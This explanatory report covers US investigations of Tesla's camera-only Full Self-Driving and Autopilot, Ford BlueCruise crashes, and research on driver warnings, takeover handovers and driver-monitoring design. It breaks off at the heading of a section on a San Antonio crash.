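Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and alert the driver in time to respond. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, has been investigating whether the system does this.

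In October 2024, NHTSA opened *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars (PE24031). It listed four crashes in which a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. A pedestrian died in one of them, on 28 November 2023. NHTSA says the Tesla struck the pedestrian, but InsideEVs reports that the car, a 2021 Model Y, hit a Toyota parked beside the road, which then struck the victim. InsideEVs adds that the public does not know whether the driver was watching the road.

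Tesla reported this crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and started developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document with which NHTSA upgraded the case on 18 March 2026, gives these dates. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In those it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

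The software records an alert immediately before impact as a detection, but such an alert is no use to the driver. NHTSA's test is whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". The driver needs time to take over and then brake, so a detector that correctly recognises fog still fails if the alert comes too late.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had been running it. This is weak evidence for the update because it comes from Tesla's own analysis after the fact, and "affected" could mean preventing a crash or only alerting the driver slightly sooner. Tesla does not claim that the update would have changed the other six. NHTSA had not yet learned when Tesla deployed the update or which cars had it, and it is concerned about the updated system as well as the original. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data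 may have led to an undercount of crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 cars and six more incidents that may be related. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. It does not mean the agency has found a defect.

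On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver and switch off. These intervals would show how much of the delay occurs before recognition and how much after. NHTSA also wants the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the detector, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It separately requests information on every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause, including any rise in misses that followed.

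Tesla's side of the case is mostly secret. When it first answered NHTSA in December 2024, it asked the agency to keep the marked material confidential permanently, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that competitors could use the details to improve their own cars. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg News's questions about the upgrade, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Its answers to the July questions were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the nine crashes and on false detections. As of early October 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no recall and no public technical reply from Tesla.

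### Would radar have helped?

One of the postponed answers concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek argues that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but the title is poor evidence of the findings, and Electrek concedes that nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA knows what the document contains.

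Radar works far better than cameras in glare, fog and dust, so it could detect a vehicle that the cameras had lost, or show that they were missing something. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to use cameras alone. He said ordinary radar "reduces signal/noise". Electrek replies that high-resolution radar has since become widely available.

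Musk's objection identifies a real difficulty. When radar registers an obstacle and the camera does not, the software needs a rule for which sensor to use. If it always brakes, it will sometimes brake for nothing, and if it brakes only when both sensors register an obstacle, radar adds little in the conditions that blind the camera. The objection is much weaker against using radar only to warn the driver, because a false warning does less harm than false braking.

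### Ford's 65 mph rule

Two BlueCruise cars killed people in 2024, although both cars had radar. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control ignored vehicles it had never detected moving, to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

The problem arises partly because radar is very good at measuring how fast the gap to an object is closing, but the gaps to a stopped car and to a bridge both close at the speed of the car carrying the radar. A vehicle that the sensors have tracked while it was moving is clearly not a bridge, even if it later stops. If it was already stationary when the sensors first detected it, the software needs to work out its shape or its height above the road to tell it from a bridge.

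A faster car has to detect obstacles from farther away, where their height is harder to judge. Braking gently at 3 m/s², a car needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but 186 metres from 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio. A sign 5 metres above the sensor is more than 5 degrees above straight ahead at 53 metres, but only about 1.5 degrees at 186 metres. At the longer distance, a small error in measuring the angle could make the system locate the sign in the road.

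False braking at motorway speed is dangerous too, since a driver following closely may run into the back of the car, and it can lead people to switch the system off. Ford's rule avoids false braking by not responding to any vehicle that has been stationary throughout the car's approach. That may be reasonable for ordinary cruise control, where the driver is steering and has little choice but to watch the road. It is much harder to defend in a hands-free mode that operates on motorways at up to 80 mph, because the rule removes the protection at the speeds at which people use that mode.

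The owner's manual did not mention the limit, and experience would have misled the driver about it. She could have seen the car slow many times behind traffic that came to a halt, because the sensors had tracked those vehicles while they were moving. Below 65 mph, it might also have slowed for vehicles that were already stationary. She would have had no reason to expect the car to treat one stopped vehicle differently from another. A sentence in the manual would have helped a little, but few people would remember it when it mattered, so a message when the car passed 65 mph would be more useful.

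Ford could also have limited hands-free driving to speeds at which the car responds to stopped vehicles. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB found that if it had kept to the limit, the collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the harm. The board considers that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision-avoidance systems at the time, but notes that a recently issued federal standard covers such situations. Adjusting a threshold trades misses against false alarms, but better sensors and software can reduce misses without adding false alarms.

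### Errors the software does not recognise

A silent failure leaves no threshold to adjust, because the software has detected nothing unusual. It can, for example, misclassify a white lorry as sky with full confidence. The nine Tesla crashes show that whether a problem is a silent failure or a developing limit depends on the detector. A car can in principle recognise fog, but when the detector misses it, the driver gets no more warning than if fog were impossible to recognise.

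A second system, using another sensor or separate software, can check whether the planned path is clear and alert the driver when its result differs from the first system's. This can catch some errors that would otherwise occur without warning, but only where the two systems fail in different circumstances. Two cameras facing the sun, for example, may both miss the same car. Each additional check also produces false alarms of its own.

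Many cars also show the vehicles they have detected on a screen. This display is more useful for learning over many trips what the car tends to miss than for deciding when to brake. A stopped car that is missing from the screen is a reason to brake, but checking the screen means looking away from the road, and a driver who has already seen the stopped car would do better to brake at once.

The remaining option is to tell drivers beforehand what kinds of error to expect, but a manufacturer's advertising can undo its warnings. A driver who believes the car can handle everything will wait longer before correcting it. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes Musk as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired,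 or that they were responsible for intervening.

### Sound, sight and vibration

Once the car has recognised a limit, the warning still has to reach a driver who may be looking elsewhere. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis on vibration signals in cars, reviews two experiments that compared pictures, sounds and vibrations in every combination. Politis and colleagues (2015) found that drivers took over faster after urgent warnings that combined several types of signal, and less well after a purely visual one. Yun and Yang (2020) likewise found that drivers did best with all three types together and worst with a visual warning alone.

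The results make sense, because an icon works only if the driver looks at it. She can hear a sound wherever she is looking, unless she is deaf or loud music drowns it out. She can feel a vibration without seeing or hearing anything, but only if she is touching the part that vibrates, so a hands-free system should vibrate the seat rather than the wheel. Combining these warnings helps because she may notice one when she misses another.

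In an earlier study by Politis and colleagues (2013), people rated warnings that used more channels as more urgent but also more annoying, although the effect on annoyance was smaller. If a car sounds a chime, flashes and shakes the seat for every patch of mist, the driver will soon want to turn the warnings off.

A car can issue warnings in stages, each with its own threshold. A quiet notice that visibility is getting worse does little harm when it is wrong, so the car can issue it early and on weak evidence. It can keep the loud alarm for when a problem is nearly certain or the driver has not responded. UN Regulation 157 requires a takeover request in a Level 3 car to escalate within four seconds and, while the car is moving, to include a signal the driver can feel. But stages take time, so a car that detects a barrier two seconds ahead should brake and start with its loudest alarm.

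In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers. The softer alert might be sensible as an early notice if false alarms had been frequent and a stronger warning reliably followed. It would be a poor choice if drivers got no other warning that the cameras cannot see, because a driver looking elsewhere would hear no sound and might miss it. The change cannot explain the fatal crash of November 2023, which happened earlier.

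A useful warning starts with the action the driver must take, then gives the reason and where the danger is, as in "Brake. Lane closed ahead." "FSD Degraded" describes the state of the software and leaves the driver to infer what to do. Xiaomi's alert mentioned an obstacle ahead, but not that the driver's lane was closed. If there is more time, the message should also say what the car will keep doing, because "Poor visibility. Take the wheel" does not make clear whether the car is still controlling its speed. For a motorway exit, the message can include the distance remaining.

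Vibration can carry some of this information too. Pandey had people play a tablet game in a simulated self-driving car while a device gave some of them vibration patterns that represented different traffic situations. Those who felt the patterns answered more questions about the road correctly, looked up less often and did not find the vibrations disruptive. Looking up less is fine in a car that can safely drive itself, but at Level 2, a signal that makes drivers feel informed without looking could make them less likely to notice errors the car does not warn them about.

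## What happens as control passes to the driver

When a driver turns the wheel or presses the brake, a partially automated car has to give up some or all of its control. Its designer has already decided whether steering and speed control end together, how abruptly they end, and whether either resumes by itself. The driver learns which functions have ended from the car's display, sounds and movement, in the few seconds when she is also dealing with whatever made her take over.

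### How firmly the driver has to steer

Under UN Regulation No. 79, the international rule on steering equipment, a driver can always override steering assistance "by deliberate action" (copy hosted by Villanyautósok, 2019). A car cannot directly detect whether an action is deliberate, so it typically measures the torque, or twisting force, on the steering column and treats anything above a threshold as an override.

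Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 3 newton-metres. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, a driver would have to pull on the rim with a force of about 16 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.6 kg bag hanging from one side. A driver who means to swerve will exceed the threshold easily, but so might one who rests a heavy arm on the wheel or reaches for something on the back seat. A higher threshold would prevent some of these accidental overrides, but a driver would have to struggle against the steering for longer when the car is heading towards a barrier, and someone with weak arms might be unable to override it.

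Cars that use torque to check for hands on the wheel make this harder. The driver has to tug the wheel now and then to show that she is holding it. If she tugs too gently, the warnings continue, and if she tugs too hard, she switches the automated steering off.

If the steering motor resists the driver just below the threshold, she has to push harder, and when the resistance suddenly stops, her push can turn the wheel further than she intended. A motor that reduces its resistance gradually avoids this lurch.

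### Accidental overrides in Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which centres the car in its lane, with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. In the cars NHTSA investigated, a firm enough pull on the wheel cancelled Autosteer but could leave cruise control on. If cruise control stayed on and the driver had not meant to take over, the car carried on at the same speed with nobody steering.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 that investigators examined in detail using video, crash recorders and data logs. In 55 of them, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident or without knowing it while cruise control stayed on. These were about a fifth of the 266 crashes left after NHTSA excluded those it could not classify, those caused by another vehicle, and those in which Autopilot was not fully engaged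 or not relevant. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

A supplemental review of 510 crashes reported between August 2022 and August 2023 found 56 more accidental overrides. These classifications are less certain because NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's own narratives. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, and the detailed set includes one injury. The true number of crashes may be higher, since Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and scraping a barrier may not set them off.

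In some of these crashes, a single pull exceeded the threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, a series of smaller inputs changed the car's heading. Either way, usually a single car ran off the road. This happened quickly because even a small heading error at high speed soon takes a car out of its lane. A car angled one degree away from its lane at 120 km/h drifts sideways at 0.58 metres per second. If it is 1.9 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane, its wheels reach the line after about 1.5 seconds. After five seconds, it has moved 2.9 metres sideways.

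Cruise control makes the loss of automatic steering harder to notice, because the car holds its speed and feels much as it did before. If the car slowed down, the driver would feel it wherever she was looking. Instead, she has to notice a chime, an icon or the drift itself. NHTSA blames the crashes on the combination of driver inattention and the system's design. An attentive driver would probably have corrected the drift within a second or two, and a car that restored its own lane centring might have corrected it for an inattentive one.

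NHTSA had to infer each driver's state of mind from the steering and the car's path. Some of these drivers may have known that Autosteer was off and steered badly. Bad steering alone is a less plausible explanation for the whole group, because so many cars left their lanes within seconds of the override.

### Resisting the driver or sharing the steering

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems on the road. When the driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then Autosteer switched off. The rivals suspended lane centring while the driver steered and restored it automatically afterwards. NHTSA believes Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. A driver who wants a little more room beside a lorry has to push against the motor, lose Autosteer and switch it on again, so she may soon stop making such adjustments.

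The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, uses the term cooperative steering for systems that stay on while the driver makes small steering adjustments. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers within the lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop centring the car. NHTSA's comparison was slightly different, as it concerned whether the assistance returns by itself afterwards.

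IIHS showed owners of these four systems a video of a driver gently steering and surveyed them on whether they knew how their own cars would respond. Drivers with cooperative steering were more likely to stay engaged and maintain control, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. Hands-free driving alone can't explain the result, because the groups with and without cooperative steering each included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But with only two systems in each group, the difference could still come from the brands or the people who buy them, and the results rely on what drivers said they do.

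The designs differ most when the driver nudges the wheel by accident.

| When the driver steers, the car… | If she meant to steer | If she nudged the wheel by accident |
|---|---|---|
| cancels lane centring but keeps cruise control | She must switch lane centring on again | The car drifts at full speed |
| cancels both | The car slows, which may surprise her and the driver behind | The slowing may alert her, but nothing steers |
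| suspends lane centring and then restores it | The assistance returns when she has finished | The car steers back, if the assistance returns in time |

Restoring lane centring therefore deals most directly with the crashes that NHTSA found. But a driver who is used to getting the assistance back may let go of the wheel when it has not returned, for example because the lane markings have disappeared. The car should restore lane centring only while it is still in its lane and can detect the markings, and should otherwise sound a warning.

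Speed control needs a stricter rule than lane centring, because restored cruise control can set a stationary car moving after a pedestrian has stepped in front of it, while restored lane centring returns a moving car to the path it was following a moment earlier. To earn a good rating under IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*, a car's adaptive cruise control must not resume automatically after a lengthy stop or when the driver is not looking at the road.

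### What recall 23V838 changed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on 12 December 2023, after NHTSA had presented its concerns in a series of meetings. The recall notice, reproduced in CarComplaintData's *Recall 23V838000*, lists among the risks a driver who "fails to recognize when Autosteer is canceled or not engaged". NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* states that the agency's analysis aligns with Tesla's conclusion, but Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla made clear in its notice that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

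The remedy was a software update in five parts, which NHTSA lists in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Four parts concern the driver's attention. Tesla tightened its attention requirements near traffic controls off the motorway, increased monitoring just after the driver switches on Autopilot, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. In the Model 3 and Model Y, it also made the alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen.

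The rest of the update addresses mode confusion. It added an optional setting that lets drivers switch on Autopilot with one pull instead of two. With this setting on, an accidental steering override cancels cruise control as well as Autosteer. The car then slows noticeably, which is meant to alert the driver that she has to steer.

This can alert the driver, but it does little to keep the car on the road. The drifting car in the earlier example reaches the edge of its lane after 1.5 seconds, and slowing at 2 m/s² would reduce its speed by only about 11 km/h in that time. The setting was off by default in recalled cars, so the owner had to find it in a menu to turn it on. The owner could also turn it off again, and NHTSA's testers found they could change it while driving. A driver who doesn't realise that her car can cancel one function and keep the other has little reason to look for a setting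 that prevents it.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ24009) to investigate whether the remedy for recall 23V838 worked. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, with no injuries recorded. The car hit something in its path in nine of the crashes and lost its grip on the road in six. The other five were accidental overrides, which NHTSA defines as crashes in which the driver cancelled Autosteer but cruise control stayed on. The new setting should have cancelled both, so those five drivers had presumably not turned it on.

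Five crashes in a little over four months is a slower pace than the 56 NHTSA counted in the supplemental year. But the count was preliminary, and Tesla did not update every car at once. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* shows that it planned to start with certain cars that had a cabin camera and newer hardware. To judge whether the crash rate fell, NHTSA needs the distance driven with and without the update, and the number of cars with the single-pull setting on. It asked Tesla to provide both by 1 July 2024.

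The agency had other doubts. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after releasing it, and had issued updates for related problems, such as hydroplaning, outside the recall.

By 28 January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure includes cars that have the software but whose drivers have not turned on the single-pull setting. As of early October 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a notice closing or upgrading RQ24009, so the query is probably still open after more than two years.

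### Ending the assistance and confirming what remains

Steering assistance can stop at once or fade over a second or two. At 120 km/h on a bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car would cross the lane line about 1.2 seconds after the assistance stopped if its wheels straightened immediately. Fading gives a driver who is not yet holding the wheel firmly time to feel the load and take it over. But if she is swerving around a pedestrian, any remaining assistance works against her. The assistance should therefore stop at once when the driver steers firmly, and fade when she presses a cancel button or when a fault ends it while her grip is light.

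Sometimes the handover comes too late for fading to help. In 53 crashes in NHTSA's detailed set, a car using Autosteer lost its grip on a wet or slippery road, and generally left its lane almost immediately after lane centring failed. The car was already sliding when control passed to the driver, so only a lower speed or an earlier handover could have helped much.

The display should name what has ended and what continues, as in "Steering off. Cruise control on." If an icon only changes from blue to grey, the driver has to remember what each colour means. A steering cancellation also needs a different sound from switching off the whole system, because the driver has to respond to it sooner. A loud alarm will annoy a driver who deliberately overrides the steering many times an hour, so the car could sound it only when the car begins to drift and nobody is correcting it.

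A May 2026 proposal to amend UN Regulation 171 would specify requirements for transitions between features, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Automatic emergency braking should stay on throughout the takeover, since switching off lane centring or cruise control is no reason to switch it off too. Autobody News' *IIHS ratings expose driving automation flaws* reports that some cars still let drivers use partial automation with emergency braking disabled, a design that IIHS's ratings discourage. These drivers lack emergency braking during the takeover, when they are most likely to need it.

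### The seconds after the switch-off

A driver who takes over still faces the danger that prompted the takeover. Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset contains clips of real takeovers, each running from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after. The clips combine video of the road with records of speed, steering, pedals and the distance to the vehicle ahead. They come from 364 drivers and 99 car models. The manufacturer's own system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot in the rest.

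Drivers who braked or steered had usually started before the system switched off, but by a median of only 0.08 seconds. We would expect such a short lead if pressing the pedal cancelled the system, and it does not mean that drivers had time to prepare for the change.

In 2,031 of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time-to-collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. That figure comes from a curve averaged over many events, so it is not a typical driver's reaction time.

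The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers they had selected as safety-critical. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover in 40% of these cases. The median driver's hardest braking in the first three seconds was 3.3 m/s², which most passengers would find sharp.

A few enthusiasts supplied much of the material. In one of Wang and Zhou's analyses, leaving out the five most prolific drivers cut the number of switch-offs from 308 to 233. Sorting the clips also involved judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed on 79.4%. The percentages therefore describe these recordings better than they describe driving in general.

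Even a perfect sample would not show that taking over caused the danger. Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is getting worse, and it will usually be worse a few seconds later. The comparison is also limited to cars that were still closing on the vehicle ahead. If neither vehicle changes speed, time-to-collision falls by one second every second, so the later period will have the lower minimum whoever is driving. When Wang and Zhou included all 3,827 takeovers with measurements from both periods, 62.5% had a lower minimum afterwards. They acknowledge that their data cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

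### A gap that shrinks while the driver brakes

Let s be the gap to the vehicle ahead, c the closing speed, and b how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. Time-to-collision is s / c. Wang and Zhou give its rate of change as:

rate of change of time-to-collision = −1 + s × b / c²

With no braking, b is zero and the rate is −1. Time-to-collision starts to rise only when b exceeds c² / s, but to avoid a collision the driver needs to brake at just over c² / (2 × s), half as much. A driver can therefore be braking hard enough to avoid a crash while her time-to-collision is still falling.

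Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, 40 metres behind a lorry moving at a constant 72 km/h. The closing speed is 10 m/s and the time-to-collision is 4 seconds. The driver touches the brake, which switches off the assistance. She then presses harder, so that the car's deceleration rises steadily from zero to 4 m/s² over two seconds and stays there.

| Time after she starts braking | Braking | Closing speed | Gap | Time-to-collision |
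|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | 40.0 m | 4.00 s |
| 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s² | 9.8 m/s | 35.0 m | 3.59 s |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m/s² | 9.0 m/s | 30.3 m | 3.37 s |
| 1.25 s | 2.5 m/s² | 8.4 m/s | 28.2 m | 3.34 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.0 m/s² | 7.8 m/s | 26.1 m | 3.37 s |
| 2.0 s | 4.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s | 22.7 m | 3.78 s |
| 3.0 s | 4.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 18.7 m | 9.33 s |
| 3.5 s | 4.0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 18.2 m | no longer closing |

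The gap shrinks for three and a half seconds after she begins to brake, but time-to-collision falls for only about the first second and a quarter. Different figures would change when the low point occurs, so its closeness to Wang and Zhou's 1.2 seconds does not confirm their result. If neither she nor the car had braked, the car would have hit the lorry after four seconds. She prevented the crash, but her takeover would still count among the 78.5% because time-to-collision was lowest after the switch-off.

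A takeover can still add to the danger if the assistance releases the brakes too early. Suppose it was already braking at 2 m/s² when the driver touched the pedal, and released the brakes at once. Her own braking starts from zero, so the table describes what follows. If the car instead kept braking at 2 m/s² until she braked harder than that, the time-to-collision would fall only to about 3.9 seconds and the gap to 21.2 metres. Releasing the brakes too early makes the smallest gap 3 metres shorter here, and in a tighter situation that could turn a near miss into a crash.

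### Which support should continue

When the driver touches the brake pedal, the car should therefore apply whichever is stronger, its own braking or hers, until she is braking harder or the danger has passed. But if she presses the accelerator or the cancel button, perhaps because the car is braking for a shadow, it should release the brakes promptly, since keeping them on would prolong the error she is trying to correct.

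Emergency braking can also add to the driver's own braking. Wang and Zhou point to dynamic brake support, an existing function that increases braking when the driver is not pressing hard enough to avoid a collision, and argue for assessing the need for it throughout the takeover. The system needs to compare the braking required with the braking the driver is applying and how fast she is increasing it. If it reacted only to a falling time-to-collision, it could brake hard unnecessarily and surprise whoever was behind. In the worked example, avoiding the lorry never requires more than 1.4 m/s² of braking, and the driver passes that level in under a second.

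For steering, the equivalent is a lane-departure function that stays on when lane centring ends. Regulation 79 describes corrective steering functions that briefly change the steering angle to keep a car from leaving its lane. Such a function could keep the car in its lane after many accidental overrides, but it should yield to firm steering, because a driver may have to leave the lane to avoid something.

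It would be better to continue this support until the car is no longer closing on anything and is steady in its lane than to end it after a fixed time. Wang and Zhou estimate that, in takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the median time until the conflict eased was 2.1 seconds, and about three-quarters had eased within five. A five-second timer would end support too early in roughly a quarter of these takeovers. The estimate is rough because the vehicle ahead dropped out of the records before the conflict had visibly eased in 772 of the 2,031 cases.

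None of this helps if the car cannot detect the hazard. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded sensor data. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, or whether the manufacturer's system had the same gap. If it did, braking support could have helped only if it had its own sensor or software.

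Some researchers want the car to go further and correct the driver. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts how well a driver will control the car in the first seconds after a handover. The model represents a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to things that approach fast and acts after a delay, and it adjusts those traits as it tracks the real driver's steering and pedal movements. In a study of 41 people that linked a real vehicle to a simulated road, it identified more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not adjust. The researchers intend such predictions to trigger help only when the driver needs it.

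Predicting a bad takeover is easier to justify than overruling the driver based on that prediction. At Level 2, the driver may be swerving to avoid something the software has missed, and the software could classify the swerve as an error. If the prediction is wrong, adding to the driver's braking does limited harm, provided that nobody is close behind, but steering against the driver could send the car back toward the hazard.

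## Checking that the driver is watching

A driver can take over in time only if she has been watching closely enough to see why she needs to. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves. Carmakers therefore fit partially automated cars with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors to estimate whether the driver is watching the road.

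### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the system and takes over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at the automated work, but has to do it in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens.

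Part of this argument applies better to cars than to industrial plants, because a plant operator has training and often has minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver may have neither. But most drivers still steer for themselves in towns, so they probably lose attention sooner than skill.

A driver who is trying to watch may notice less as time passes (declining vigilance). She may also check the system less because it has usually worked (automation complacency). Complacency is hard to avoid because her experience supports it. Suppose a system makes an error needing prompt correction once in every 60,000 seconds of driving, or about 17 hours. If she looks away for five seconds, the chance that an error begins in that time is 1 in 12,000. If she looks away like this 20 times an hour, she will go 600 hours, on average, before an error begins while she is looking away.

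The driver's risk depends on how often the system errs and how often she looks away. If an update makes errors ten times rarer, and she responds by looking away 50% of the time instead of 5%, her risk stays the same.

People also miss hazards more often when they are rare. The NTSB cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes and looked for sudden, obvious hazards. When 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of them. In an earlier experiment, where half the scenes contained a hazard, people needed about a quarter to half a second of video to reach 80% accuracy. Short clips in a laboratory cannot give a miss rate for real roads, but supervising a good system resembles the 1% condition, because drivers see nothing wrong almost every time they look at the road.

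The NTSB reviewed studies of real driving, which found that people using Level 2 systems handled phones and screens more, and took longer glances away from the road, than when driving manually. Drivers did more of this with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer that couldn't steer for as long without interruption. In a survey of owners of three manufacturers' systems, the share who were comfortable treating their car as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

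### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot illustrates what can happen when supervision fails. In 143 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
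|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The hazard was therefore visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. At 120 km/h, a driver with five seconds must start braking firmly within about 2.2 seconds to stop in time, so some attentive drivers might still have crashed, though at a lower speed. A driver with ten seconds can take about seven to notice the hazard and still stop.

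For 135 crashes, NHTSA could also determine what the driver did. Less than a second before impact, 82% of these drivers had not yet braked and 78% had not yet steered. Firm braking for less than a second slows a car by at most about 22 km/h.

In July 2023, for example, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of an articulated lorry that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site of the fatal crash, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

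These figures show that Tesla's checks were too weak. According to NHTSA, the drivers in these crashes had met the company's criteria for paying attention, as they stood before the December 2023 recall. The figures cannot show how often supervision fails, because they leave out drivers who braked in time. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check on drivers with a system that they could use very widely. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it thought could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

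### What a torque sensor and a camera can measure

The older way to check on a driver is to measure the torque she applies to the steering wheel. This can show that something is turning the wheel, but not where she is looking. It can also miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. In the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds, according to the NTSB. The driver may have held the wheel for longer, but the torque record can't show whether he did.

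A torque check is also slow, because a driver on a straight road has little reason to turn the wheel. In its hands-required mode, BlueCruise first warns the driver after 15 seconds without torque, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 500 metres. The driver can then pass the check with a small tug on the wheel while still looking at a phone, and some drivers have found ways to defeat such sensors altogether.

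A camera gives more direct evidence. In the Mustang Mach-E, it sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's head and eyes. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments, a side window or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen. The gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 6.6 cm at the bottom edge of the windscreen.

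If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, BlueCruise shows a visual alert on the instrument display and usually sounds a chime. If she is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds after the visual alert. If she still does not look up, a continuous sound and a vibration follow, and eventually the car brakes.

The NTSB notes that Ford designed this camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford function monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only while she steers manually. When the car steers itself, a tired driver loses that protection, even though she may then find it harder to stay alert.

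Torque sensors and cameras don't measure whether the driver understands what is in front of her. Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track with a highly reliable but imperfect system. Their reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit an obstacle while looking at it, because they expected the car to avoid it. A monitoring system would have classed them as attentive. It would also have to measure what the driver expected the car to do to catch this kind of error.

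### San Antonio: looking at the road without seeing the car

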